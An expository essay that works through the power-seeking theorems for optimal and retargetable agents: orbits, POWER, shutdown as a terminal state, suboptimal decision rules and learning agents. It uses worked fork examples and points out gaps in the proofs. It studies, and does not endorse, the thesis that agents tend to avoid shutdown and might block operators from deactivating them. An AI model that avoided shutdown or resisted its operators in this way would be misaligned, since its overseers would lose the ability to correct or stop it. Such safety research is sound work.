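# Power-seeking and retargetability theorems beyond optimal agents: what is proved, what is open, and what machines could settle

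## What do the original theorems prove, and what do they assume?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008 under the name "basic AI drives", and Nick Bostrom gave it its present name in 2012. For example, neither a machine that proves theorems nor one that makes paperclips can do its job once someone has switched it off. Critics, including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, have answered that people who worry about this are attributing human instincts to machines that need not have them.

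For a long time, both sides argued mostly in words. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) gave an early mathematical treatment in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They considered one agent with a fixed utility function and proved conditions under which all its best plans take resources from a region of the universe to which it is indifferent. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead studied how optimal behavior in a fixed environment varies across all possible goals. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, staying alive and keeping options open is optimal for at least half of those goals.

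### The setting and a small example

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model an environment as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The agent always knows which state it is in. A policy picks an action in every state. A reward function represents a goal by assigning each state a number, which the agent receives as reward whenever it visits that state.

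The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. When γ is near 0, little beyond the next state matters. As γ approaches 1, long-run rewards dominate, and the natural quantity to maximise becomes the average reward per step. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more total discounted reward from any starting state. The optimal value of a state, V*, is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from that state.

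An agent starts at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches state a and stays there forever. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it can choose b or c, and it then stays in that state forever. Only long-run reward counts, and we consider all six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to a, b and c.

| Reward at a | Reward at b | Reward at c | Optimal turn | Optimal turn after swapping the rewards of a and b |
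|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left | right |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left | right |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right | left |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right | left |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right | right |

Right is optimal in four cases and left in two. The set-up includes nothing about survival or ambition. Right is optimal more often because the agent heads for whichever state carries the 10, and two of the three candidates lie to the right.

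### Orbits, and what "most" means

The six assignments in the table make up an orbit, which is the set of all versions of one reward function that come from swapping which states get which numbers. The numbers 10, 5 and 0 have one orbit, and 1000, 2 and −3 have another. Strictly speaking, an orbit includes every way of assigning the numbers to all five states, including the starting point and the junction. With five different numbers there are 120 versions, and right is optimal in 80 of them. The proportion is the same as before because the reward an agent collects on the way doesn't affect the long-run average it maximises.

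Turner and colleagues use orbits to give "most" a precise meaning. An inequality holds for most reward functions when, in every orbit, it holds strictly for at least as many members as its reverse holds strictly for. They apply the same definition to probability distributions over reward functions, since these can be shuffled in the same way. A known reward function is a distribution with all its weight on that function.

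This "most" is weaker than the everyday word because an even split satisfies it, but stronger because it must hold in every orbit. The theorems also prove that, under a further condition, the reverse claim is false, so the orbits can't all be ties: at least one leans strictly towards the larger set of options.

An option here is a list of how much (discounted) time some policy spends in each state, and its value is the sum of the time in each state multiplied by the reward there. Option set B "contains a copy" of option set A when swapping some states turns A into a subset of B. The swap must be its own inverse, so it exchanges states in pairs and leaves the rest alone. In the example, swapping a with b turns {a} into {b}, which is a subset of {b, c}. No swap turns {b, c} into a subset of {a}, because swapping states doesn't change the number of options in a set.

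### Why the larger set never loses

The last column of the table shows how the proof works in a small case. Swapping the rewards of a and b turns both assignments that make left optimal into assignments that make right optimal. Of the four assignments that make right optimal, two now make left optimal and the other two still make right optimal. Each assignment that favours left can therefore be paired with a different one that favours right, and two more assignments favour right.

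The general argument takes only a line or two more. Write best(A, R) for the highest value that any option in A attains under reward function R, and let φ be the swap that turns A into part of B. Suppose that R strictly favours A, so that best(A, R) > best(B, R). Now shuffle the rewards with φ. An option keeps its value when the same swap acts on both the option and the rewards, which gives the chain

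best(B, φR) ≥ best(φA, φR) = best(A, R) > best(B, R) ≥ best(φA, R) = best(A, φR).

The two "≥" signs hold because φA is part of B, and the final equality holds because φ undoes itself. Comparing the first and last terms shows that φR strictly favours B. Since φ maps different reward functions to different reward functions, at least as many members of every orbit favour B as favour A.

If the fork has a third branch, straight on to d, then going right is optimal only if it also beats d, and a carelessly chosen swap might move d as well. The argument still holds if the swap leaves the outside options, here d, unchanged, and some of the less transparent conditions in the theorems ensure this.

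One swap guarantees only that at least as many assignments favour right as favour left. In the example, four favour right and two favour left, because a second swap, of a with c, also works and gives each left-favouring assignment another right-favouring partner. Turner and colleagues asked whether a million suitable swaps would mean a more pronounced tendency than one, but left the general question to later work. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives lower bounds on the strength of the tendency. The chapter with these bounds also extends the results from optimal agents to "retargetable" ones, whose choices can be reversed by permuting a goal parameter.

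### POWER

So far the example is about options, and the title of the paper is about power. The bridge is a measure that Turner and colleagues write in capitals, following a philosophical account of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, a discount rate γ and a distribution D over reward functions,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions R drawn from D. In words: ask how well an optimal agent would do from s under each goal, and average over goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over being where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

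In the example, an agent at a gets whatever reward a carries, so its POWER there is the average reward of a. At the junction it gets the better of b and c, so its POWER is the average of the larger of their two rewards. If the six assignments have equal weight, POWER is 5 at a and 25/3 at the junction. If each state's reward is instead an independent uniform random number between 0 and 1, the values are 1/2 and 2/3.

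An action seeks more POWER than another when it leads, in expectation, to a state with at least as much POWER. Because the definition only compares actions, an agent choosing between two states with very little POWER still "seeks POWER" by picking the one with slightly more.

POWER depends on the distribution. If all the weight is on the first row of the table, a has POWER 10 and the junction has POWER 5. The general claims about POWER are therefore also claims about most distributions, like those about optimal actions. A state whose options contain a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER for most distributions, and the same swapping argument proves it. Each comparison covers only one pair of states. Even if the junction has more POWER than x for most distributions, and x has more than a for most distributions, both comparisons may not hold together for most distributions,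 because the two majorities may contain different members of the orbit.

A smaller result limits how much POWER can change in a reversible step. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and all rewards lie within a range of width w, then their POWER differs by at most w(1 − γ). For a far-sighted agent, γ is close to 1 and this bound is close to zero, so a step it can immediately reverse, such as a step across a room, barely changes POWER. Large differences require steps that are hard to undo.

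The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which seeking POWER is suboptimal for most goals.

### The three results

Proposition 6.9 holds at every discount rate. Suppose that, at some state, the options open after going right contain a copy of the options open after going left. If going left never leads back to the starting state, then for most distributions going right seeks at least as much POWER. If the agent can also reach the states that follow these two actions only by going left, going right, or taking an action equivalent to one of them, then for most distributions going right is at least as likely to be optimal. With left and right swapped, both conclusions fail if going right also offers an option outside the copy that is the unique best choice for some reward function.

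Turner gave an example of this when Daniel Filan interviewed him on the podcast AXRP. Before going to the shops, you can phone a friend and ask for a lift, or phone and say that you never want to speak to them again. Everything you can do after the second call has a matching version that you can do after the first, and after the first you can also get the lift.

The matching has to be exact, and the fork above fails this test. Going left reaches a in one step, while going right takes two steps to reach b or c, so once timing matters, no swap turns the left option into one of the options on the right. We can fix this by adding a junction to the left branch whose only exit leads to a. Then we can swap the two junctions and swap a with b, and the proposition applies at every discount rate.

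The repair matters, as a count by hand shows. Without it, if γ = 1/2 and the rewards −2, 0, 1, 1, 1 are shuffled over the five states, going left is better exactly when the reward of a exceeds half the reward of the junction plus half the better of b and c. Of the 20 distinct arrangements, left is strictly better in 9, right is strictly better in 7, and 4 are ties, so the branch with fewer options is better more often across the orbit. An agent that goes left gets the full reward of 1 per step if a has reward 1, while an agent that goes right needs a reward of 1 at both the junction and at least one of b and c. That extra requirement can outweigh the benefit of having more choice.

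Theorem 6.13 avoids the timing problem by using average reward, which depends only on the share of time a policy eventually spends in each state. The paper calls this long-run pattern a recurrent state distribution. The example has three such patterns, with all the time spent in a, b or c. Take two sets of patterns, D and D′, such that D contains a copy of D′. Suppose also that neither set shares any state with the remaining patterns that are uniquely optimal for some reward function. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, D contains an optimal pattern at least as often as D′ does. The theorem applies to the unrepaired fork because the extra step at the junction doesn't affect the long-run average.

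Corollary 6.14 is the special case that applies most widely. It concerns 1-cycles, which are states where the agent can stay indefinitely. Suppose there are at least two 1-cycles that the agent can reach with certainty and then stay in. Then, for any one of them, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be average-optimal as ending up there, for most distributions. If there are three or more such 1-cycles, the reverse claim fails.

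The corollary is broad because it needs almost no symmetry. It compares one pattern with all the rest, so nothing remains outside the comparison that a swap could disturb. A copy of a single state is also easy to find, since the state can be exchanged with any other 1-cycle. In the example, the chosen state is a, and the table shows its exchange with b.

### From the corollary to shutdown

The corollary concerns where an agent ends up. It implies that a robot maximising average reward will tend not to stay forever in one particular spot in the middle of a room, but the robot may still pause there or pass through.

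Shutdown is different because people usually model it as a terminal state, one in which every action leads back to the same state. An agent that enters a terminal state can never leave, so if most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere, most make it optimal never to enter. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. They keep the rules of movement, discard the score, and treat each "game over" screen as a terminal state that displays the final position. Being caught by the nearest ghost leads to one such screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other long-run patterns available. Most reward functions therefore make it average-optimal to avoid the ghost, although hardly any of them resemble the real score.

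The conclusion depends on how the game is modelled. On AXRP, Filan asked what happens if the game shows the same "game over" screen however it ends, and Turner agreed that the result then no longer holds. Dying now and dying on level 53 lead to the same final state, so an agent that maximises average reward is indifferent between them. Filan said he wouldn't expect a smart agent to behave this way, and Turner accepted that maximising discounted reward, with γ high but below 1, would suit the case better.

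A different model of the environment can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose a modeller divides "shut down" into three distinct final states among which the agent can choose, and leaves only b and c for survival. The left branch then contains a copy of the right one, and most goals favour shutdown. The theorem therefore proves what follows from a given model, but the modeller decides how many different futures each branch contains. It seems reasonable to think that a running machine has far more possible futures in the real world than a stopped one, but that is a judgement about the world that the proof does not establish.

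Turner and colleagues also suggest that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. This too goes beyond the corollary. It holds in an MDP where the agent can block the off-switch and the operators are part of the transition dynamics.

### What the theorems take for granted

The results assume an optimal policy, meaning one that cannot be improved, which is a stronger assumption than competence. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. They construct an environment with an astronomical number of actions, where one side has two final states that are easy to find and the other has three, two of which can each be reached by only one action. The side with three has at least as much POWER for most distributions,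 but an agent that learns by trying actions at random would in practice have more to choose from on the side with two.

The theorems assume that the environment is a finite MDP. Their proofs count the members of an orbit. With infinitely many states, an orbit can be infinite, and "at least as many" would then need a new definition.

The theorems assume full observability, meaning that the policy takes the true state as its input. They do not cover an agent at the fork that cannot tell b from c. Turner and colleagues say that most real tasks are only partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but do not prove it.

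The theorems assume that reward attaches to states, and this assumption matters. Suppose the agent in the example cared only about whether it turned left or right, and not about what came afterwards. There would be two rewards and two ways to assign them, one favoring each turn, so the extra options on the right would make no difference. Turner made the general point on AXRP that if an agent values actions for their own sake and not for their consequences, instrumental convergence disappears unless one adds further assumptions.

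Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13 need exact symmetry, meaning that a swap must turn one set of options into part of the other. The proofs do not cover approximate matches. If the road to b has a one per cent chance of a detour and the road to a does not, the symmetry fails. Turner told AXRP that he suspected some form of continuity, so that changing a probability by 0.0001 would only slightly weaken the conclusion. The original paper leaves this to future work.

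The broadest results, Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14, set the discount rate to 1, so they do not cover an agent with γ = 0.99. If a has reward 5, b has reward 10, and the road to b passes through 69 states with zero reward, that agent goes left to a, because 0.99 to the power 69 is just under one half. An agent that maximises average reward goes right to b however long the road is. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER varies continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. They leave open whether the same holds for the probability that an action is optimal.

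The last assumption is that every member of an orbit counts equally, so "for most" refers only to the number of members. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others to be the goal someone actually specifies, and adds in its discussion that designers usually try to specify a good goal.

This assumption is much weaker than assuming that rewards come from a particular random distribution, such as an independent uniform draw for each state. The theorems need no such distribution because they hold for each orbit separately, for 10, 5 and 0 as much as for 1000, 2 and −3, even if one orbit is a thousand times more likely than another. The independent uniform draw is a special case in which shuffling the states leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has a single member and "for most" becomes an ordinary inequality. The two assumptions are easy to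 confuse, and Turner encouraged the confusion a little when he agreed with Filan's suggestion on AXRP that "tend" roughly means "on average over a distribution of goals".

The weighting within an orbit does matter once someone turns the count into a probability. If all six rows of the table are equally likely, the agent goes right with probability 2/3. Someone who thinks the designers will put the 10 on *a* with probability 0.9 should expect the agent to go left with probability 0.9, and the theorems are consistent with that.

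## Does the agent have to be optimal?

The agent does not have to be optimal. The proof that the larger set never loses used only two facts about a maximiser: its ranking of an option stays the same when the same swap is applied to both the option and the rewards, and adding options to a set never lowers the value of the best one. Many agents that are far from optimal have similar properties. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) builds a general theorem on this observation. It drops optimality and requires only retargetability, which means that a change of goal can redirect the agent.

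The new theorem covers agents that choose badly among the outcomes they can bring about, but not every agent that chooses well and then fails to bring about the outcome it chose. Real machines often fail in the second way.

### Retargetability, simple and n-fold

An agent whose decision procedure has a parameter θ picks an outcome in the set A with probability p(A | θ). At the fork from the previous section, A is {a}, B is {b, c}, and θ is the assignment of rewards. The parameter need not be a goal, as long as it makes sense to permute it. One of Turner and Tadepalli's toy procedures takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and picks from A only if the number is 1.

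A parameter θ favours A if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ). A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B (Definition 3.3) if a single permutation φ turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.

The n-fold version (Definition 3.5) asks for n permutations φ₁, ..., φₙ for each orbit, with three conditions on them:

1. If θ favours A, then every φᵢθ favours B.
2. Every such φᵢθ is still in Θ, the set of parameters under consideration.
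3. Two different permutations never send A-favouring members of the orbit to the same place. If θ and θ′ both favour A, and i ≠ j, then φᵢθ ≠ φⱼθ′.

Theorem 3.6 states that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, every orbit has at least n times as many members that strictly favour B as strictly favour A. When n = 1, the third condition holds automatically, and the theorem reduces to the claim for simply retargetable procedures.

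The proof is a count. Fix an orbit, let O_A be its members that favour A, and let O_B be its members that favour B. Conditions 1 and 2 put the image φᵢO_A inside O_B for each i. A permutation can be undone, so it never merges two members, and φᵢO_A has exactly as many members as O_A. By condition 3, the n images don't overlap. Hence

|O_B| ≥ |φ₁O_A ∪ ... ∪ φₙO_A| = |φ₁O_A| + ... + |φₙO_A| = n|O_A|.

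At the fork, the swaps of a with b and of a with c meet all three conditions. Their images can't overlap, because one moves the 10 to b and the other moves it to c.

The theorem fails without condition 3. For example, an agent could go left exactly when the rewards at a, b and c are (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) or (5, 0, 10). Swapping a with b turns each of these into one of the other three arrangements, and so does swapping a with c. Both swaps work, yet the agent goes left in only three of the six arrangements, because the swaps' images overlap. The first swap takes (10, 5, 0) to (5, 10, 0), and the second takes (0, 10, 5) to the same arrangement. Turner and Tadepalli use a table with this pattern to show that their general lemma needs an assumption of this kind.

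Knowledge about the designers can enter through condition 2. If they would only ever put the 10 at a, then Θ contains the two assignments that favour left and none that favour right. Both swaps lead out of Θ, so the condition fails.

The definition also includes some agents that can't be retargeted in the ordinary sense. It restricts only the parameters that favour A, so an agent that ignores its goal counts as retargetable from left to right if it always goes right, but not if it always goes left. The agent that always goes right meets the condition trivially, because none of its parameters favour left.

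### Which decision rules qualify

Turner and Tadepalli check seven decision rules in Proposition A.11. In each, the agent has a utility for each outcome and faces a finite menu C of outcome lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes that some policy brings about. B must contain n copies of A, meaning there are n swaps, each of which carries A onto a part of B and leaves fixed the parts onto which the other swaps carry A. Each swap must also leave the menu as a whole unchanged. For all seven rules, in every orbit, the utility functions that make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to 1.

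An agent may pick the lottery with the highest expected utility, or pick at random among those tied for highest, which the paper treats as a separate rule. It may also pick the lottery with the lowest expected utility. Minimising is no harder to handle than maximising, because an agent that minimises u maximises −u, and −u has an orbit like any other utility function.

A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each option with probability proportional to e^(utility/T), where the temperature T sets how noisy the choice is. A best-of-k agent draws k options at random from the menu and takes the best. A satisficer picks at random among the options that reach some threshold. A quantilizer ranks the options and draws from the top fraction q, as measured by some base distribution, which is uniform in Proposition A.11.

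Turner and colleagues compare the count within an orbit to a vote in which each member backs the side it strictly favours. Here is the vote at the fork for the rewards 10, 5 and 0 under several rules and settings.

| Decision rule | Favour right | Favour left | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimise | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
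| Best of 2 random draws | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisfice, threshold 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisfice, threshold 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Quantilize, top half | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Quantilize, top two thirds | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick an outcome uniformly at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The minimiser goes left when a carries the 0, which happens in two of the six cases. The satisficer with threshold 3 accepts both the 10 and the 5. If a carries the 0, the satisficer must go right. In the other four cases, there is one acceptable outcome on each side, so it goes left or right with equal probability.

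Theorem A.13 explains why such different rules behave alike. It covers every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the number of options and their expected utilities, not on which outcomes they lead to. This includes strange agents, such as one that picks whatever has utility closest to 7. At the fork, that agent always goes for the 5, and the vote is again 4 to 2. The theorem also covers mixtures, such as an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to maximise or minimise. The vote for that agent is 2 to 0, with four ties.

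The proof needs two properties, which take the place of the two facts about maximisers. If a swap φ leaves the menu unchanged, then p(φX | φu) = p(X | u), because relabelling the outcomes and the utilities together leaves every expected utility as it was. And if X is part of Y, then p(X | u) ≤ p(Y | u), because p is a probability. Now suppose that u favours A and that φ carries A into B. Then

p(B | φu) ≥ p(φA | φu) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(φA | u) = p(A | φu),

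so φu favours B. This is the chain from the maximiser's proof with "best value" replaced by "probability of being picked".

That gives condition 1, and condition 2 is automatic because every utility function is allowed. Condition 3 takes one more step. Let φ₁ carry A to B₁ and φ₂ carry A to B₂, and suppose the two swaps send two A-favouring utility functions, u and w, to the same place v. Since φ₁ leaves B₂ alone,

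p(B₁ | v) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(B₂ | u) = p(B₂ | v).

The same argument starting from w gives p(B₂ | v) > p(B₁ | v). The two inequalities can't both be true, so the images never overlap and Theorem 3.6 applies.

The quantilizer case assumes a uniform base distribution, which is a real restriction. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers, and their usual appeal is that the base distribution can concentrate on behaviour people already consider acceptable. Suppose the base distribution puts 0.9 on a and 0.05 on each of b and c, and the agent draws from the top half. Even when a is the worst option, b and c make up only 0.1 of the top 0.5 and a makes up the other 0.4, so the agent goes left with probability 0.8. That probability is at least 0.8 in all six cases, so the vote is 6 to 0 for left.

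Theorem A.13 doesn't apply here because the rule now depends on which option is which. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to base distributions that give every option in B at least as much weight as every option in A. Even if true, this would not cover the example, because its base distribution favors the options in A.

### What a tie does to "for most"

The satisficer's four ties affect how to read all of these results. "At least n times as many" compares the number of members that strictly favour B with the number that strictly favour A, and ignores members that favour neither. The satisficer therefore meets a 2-to-1 guarantee with two members favouring B and none favouring A, although only a third of the goals make the agent more likely to go right than left. Turner and Tadepalli write in a caption that two thirds of the permutations strictly favour the larger set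 under each of the four rules they tabulate, but their figures for the satisficer give two in six.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the weak inequality p(B | θ) ≥ p(A | θ), which allows ties, holds for at least n/(n + 1) of the members of every orbit. At the fork, this lower bound is two thirds. For the satisficer with threshold 3, the inequality holds for all six members, and the satisficer is indifferent in four of them.

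If that satisficer's threshold is raised to 11, no outcome is good enough. Under the paper's definition both probabilities are then zero, so the vote is 0 to 0 and the 2-to-1 guarantee still holds. The definition of copies is also worded so that a set contains a million copies of itself, through the "swap" that moves nothing. Every set therefore has a million-to-one guarantee against itself, which holds only because zero is at least a million times zero. None of this is a mistake in the mathematics, but Proposition A.11 and Theorem A.13 lack a clause that the theorems about optimal policies included. Under that clause, the reverse claim fails and some orbit must lean strictly towards the larger set.

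The vote also records only which direction is more likely in each case, not by how much. An agent that picks uniformly at random goes right with probability 2/3 in all six cases, so its vote is 6 to 0 for right. The maximiser goes right with certainty in four cases and never in the other two, so its vote is 4 to 2. But every rule in the table goes right with probability exactly 2/3 when averaged over the six cases, because over the whole orbit it treats the three outcomes the same.

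The Boltzmann agent shows that the vote may have little to do with competence. Below a temperature of about 10.4, the vote is 4 to 2 for right. Above that, it is 6 to 0, because even a reward of 10 at a is not enough to outweigh the two alternatives together. The higher temperature makes the agent worse at pursuing its goal but does not change its average behaviour over the orbit.

### Larger option sets and proportionally stronger tendencies

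Turner and colleagues left open how much the number of suitable swaps matters. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the effect is proportional. If one branch has 500 times as many options as another, for example, the agent should prefer the larger branch under at least 500 times as many reward functions as the smaller one. They prove this for average-reward maximisers (Theorem D.11).

Suppose two sets of long-run patterns, D and D′, meet the same condition on the remaining patterns as in Theorem 6.13, but now D contains n copies of D′. Then every orbit of reward functions has at least n times as many members for which D but not D′ contains an optimal pattern as members for which the reverse is true. Similarly, every orbit of distributions over reward functions has at least n times as many members for which D is more likely than D′ to contain an optimal pattern as members for which it is less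 likely.

D may also contain leftovers that belong to none of the n copies, and a swap could move those outside the menu. The proof therefore removes the leftovers first, which can only help D′ because it then faces less competition. The swaps now leave the menu unchanged, so the n-fold count holds. The proof then puts the leftovers back, which can only help D because they belong to it.

Corollary D.12 is the version to use in practice. Suppose k of the states where the agent can stay for ever are on one side of the comparison, and at least n × k others are available. Then, in every orbit, the reward functions that favour avoiding the k states outnumber those that favour going to them by at least n to 1. Turner and Tadepalli apply this to a small environment from the earlier paper, which has one dead end and three other states where the agent can stay. The earlier theorem showed that avoiding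 the dead end is average-optimal for at least half of every orbit, and the corollary raises this to three quarters. For Pac-Man, they suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it average-optimal to die at once.

They also apply the idea to a planner for *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The planner picks the screen with the highest reward at step 1,000 and then plays to reach it. Some screens show other rooms or items from them, so they can appear only if the player has left the first room. The n for which leaving beats staying is the number of these screens divided by the number of all other reachable screens, rounded down. This calculation favors staying, because it counts all the other screens toward staying, even though a player could leave, return, and finish on one of them.

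These ratios depend more visibly on the modeller's choices than the bare majority did. Suppose someone describing the fork records the exact position of a speck of dust at c, splitting c into 1,000 distinct final states. The action Right then leads to 1,001 outcomes, and the guarantee rises from 2:1 to 1,001:1. The agent and the physical situation are the same, but the set of goals being counted has changed, and most of them now depend on the dust's position. A figure like one in a million therefore describes a particular list of outcomes, and it applies to the world only as far as that list does.

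Rounding down also weakens the guarantee. If there are two final states on the left and three on the right, only one whole copy of the left fits in the right, so the theorem guarantees only that right does at least as well as left. But five different rewards can be arranged in 120 ways, and the highest is on the right in 72 of them and on the left in 48, a ratio of 3 to 2. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that fractional guarantees like this hold in general, but leave the proof open.

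### Ten steps to b

The suboptimal agents so far may choose a poor outcome, but they always reach the one they choose. In the next example, the agent aims at whichever outcome has the highest reward but may fail to reach it. Reaching b or c, on the right branch, now takes ten correct steps in a row. The agent misses each step with probability 0.1, and any miss drops it into a, where it stays. If it aims for a, it always gets there.

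The probability of ten correct steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. In the two cases where a has the 10, the agent is certain to reach it. In the other four, the agent aims for b or c, gets there with probability 0.35, and ends in a with probability 0.65. So in all six cases the agent is more likely to end in the smaller set, which contains only a.

This does not contradict Theorem 3.6, because the theorem assumes retargetability, which fails here. Retargetability requires a permutation that turns an assignment favouring a into one favouring {b, c}, and no assignment favours {b, c}. The relabelling property does not hold. When the 10 is at a, the agent reaches a with probability 1, but when the 10 is moved to b, it reaches b with probability only 0.35. Turner and Tadepalli list non-retargetable decision-making among the cases where their results may not apply.

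The agent in this example isn't especially clumsy, and a small change in its skill flips the result. If it misses each step with probability below about 0.067, it completes the journey more often than not, and the vote returns to 4 to 2 for right. At the original error rate, the vote also returns to 4 to 2 if the journey takes six steps, because the agent then succeeds with probability 0.53, but not if it takes seven, because that probability falls to 0.48.

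Whether the theorem applies depends as much on the direction of the errors as on their size. If misses scattered the agent evenly over a, b and c, and a also took ten steps to reach, the relabelling property would hold again and the theorem would apply, however often the agent missed. If going left were the hard part and misses ended in b, the agent would favour right in every case. The theorem would still apply, because it places no condition on parameters that favour the larger set. Errors are a problem when they push the agent towards the smaller set, which is easy to imagine wherever an agent needs skill to survive but not to be destroyed.

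The agent still sets off to the right in four cases out of six, and this would be the better choice even if it knew its own error rate. With 5 at a and 10 at b, for example, aiming for b yields 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 5, or about 6.7 on average, against 5 for going left. Attempts therefore still favor right by 4 to 2, while results favor left by 6 to 0. For someone worried about an AI system trying to avoid shutdown, whether or not it succeeds, the attempts are the relevant count, and the ten-step example is much less reassuring about them.

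### Random destinations and random steering

Turner and Tadepalli describe their results as covering agents "from optimal, to random", which is true if a random agent is one that chooses its outcome at random. Their random player of *Montezuma's Revenge* picks one of the screens that could be showing at step 1,000, each with equal probability, and then carries out a plan that produces it. Most of those screens lie beyond the first room, so this player tends to leave that room. Pressing buttons at random is different. Turner and Tadepalli draw the same distinction in a footnote, between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

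In the ten-step fork, if each step on the right branch offers two actions and only one is correct, an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random and travels there without error goes right with probability 2/3. An agent that picks each action at random completes all ten steps with probability 1 in 1,024. Both agents choose at random and ignore reward, but the first must navigate the environment perfectly to reach the outcome it picks.

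The formal results build this mastery into the menu C, which is a set of outcome lotteries. Each lottery appears in C once, however many policies produce it. On the right branch, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible action sequences end in outcome a, but they count as a single option. A rule that chose at random among policies would weight outcome a by all 1,023.

The same caution applies to the other rules in Proposition A.11, whose names are also used for step-by-step procedures. The Boltzmann-rational agent in the theorem applies its formula once, to complete outcomes. An agent might instead apply the formula at every step. If the better of two actions is worth about 2.2T more than the other, such an agent takes it with probability 0.9, so it errs as often as the ten-step traveller. It can be Boltzmann-rational at each step and still end in *a* most of the time under every assignment of rewards.

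A retargetable procedure can even tend towards death. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five actions, and Turner and Tadepalli assume that all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. An agent that assigns rewards to the actions themselves, and takes the one with the highest reward, can be redirected from climbing down to any of the other four. At least four times as many permutations of its rewards therefore lead to a fatal action as to climbing down. An agent that assigns rewards to where it ends up will climb down under most reward functions, because it must be alive to reach most of the places it could end up. Theorem 3.6 holds for both agents. The direction of the tendency depends on whether permuting the parameter, here the rewards, changes the agent's next action or its eventual destination.

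## Do the results cover an agent that is still learning?

The results cover some learning agents. Theorem 3.6 only concerns how permuting a parameter changes the probabilities of two sets of outcomes, so the procedure that produces those probabilities can include a whole training run. The hard part is showing that a given training run is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for one very simple learner and give a less formal argument for a video game. They also conjecture that if a procedure converges to one that has the tendency, it will have the tendency itself after a finite time. The conjecture needs more conditions than one might expect.

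### Training as a decision procedure

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm lets an agent act, records the reward, and adjusts the policy so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose we fix everything about the training except the reward function θ, including the environment, the algorithm, how the policy is initialised and the number of steps. Training then maps each θ to a probability distribution over policies, because exploration involves chance and two runs with the same θ can end in different policies.

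Running each of these policies from the starting state gives a distribution over trajectories, which are sequences of what the agent sees and does. Averaging over the policies gives P(A | θ), the probability that training on θ produces an agent whose trajectory falls in the set A. The earlier definition of retargetability then applies with P in place of p.

In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, the training process is retargetable and the trained policy seeks power. A finished policy may have no reward parameter left to permute. The tendency is a claim about the reward functions designers might have trained on. It does not establish what goal, if any, the policy keeps in situations unlike its training.

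Theorem A.13 is of little help here because it covers rules that depend only on the expected utilities of the options. A learner's choices also depend on its initial estimates, the order in which it tries actions, and how easily it comes across each outcome. Any of these can make it treat *a* and *b* differently even when they carry the same reward.

### Five arms and a hundred trials

The proved case is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same five arms. Each arm gives its own fixed reward. A contains the first arm and B contains the other four. The learner keeps an estimate of each arm's reward. On each trial, it pulls the arm with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise pulls one of the other arms at random (ε-greedy exploration). It then replaces its estimate for the arm it pulled with the reward it just received. After 100 trials, training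 outputs the policy of pulling the arm with the highest estimate.

Since payments never vary, the learner needs to pull the best arm only once to know what it pays. On any trial where that arm is not already the favourite, the learner tries it with probability ε/4. So after T trials, the learned policy picks the best arm with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)^T.

Turner and Tadepalli treat this as approximately 1 for T = 100. The learner then favours the first arm only when that arm has the highest reward, and swapping its reward with another arm's makes that other arm the best. The four possible swaps give four different reward functions, so the learner is 4-retargetable. In every orbit, the learner favours B under at least four times as many reward functions as it favours A.

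Two steps in this proof need assumptions that the paper does not state. The first assumption is that ε is not too small. The bound is 0.92 when ε = 0.1, but only 0.22, far from 1, when ε = 0.01. The second is that the starting estimates are symmetric. The paper allows any starting estimates and then argues that the learner must treat equally good arms alike, which does not follow if the estimates start out unequal.

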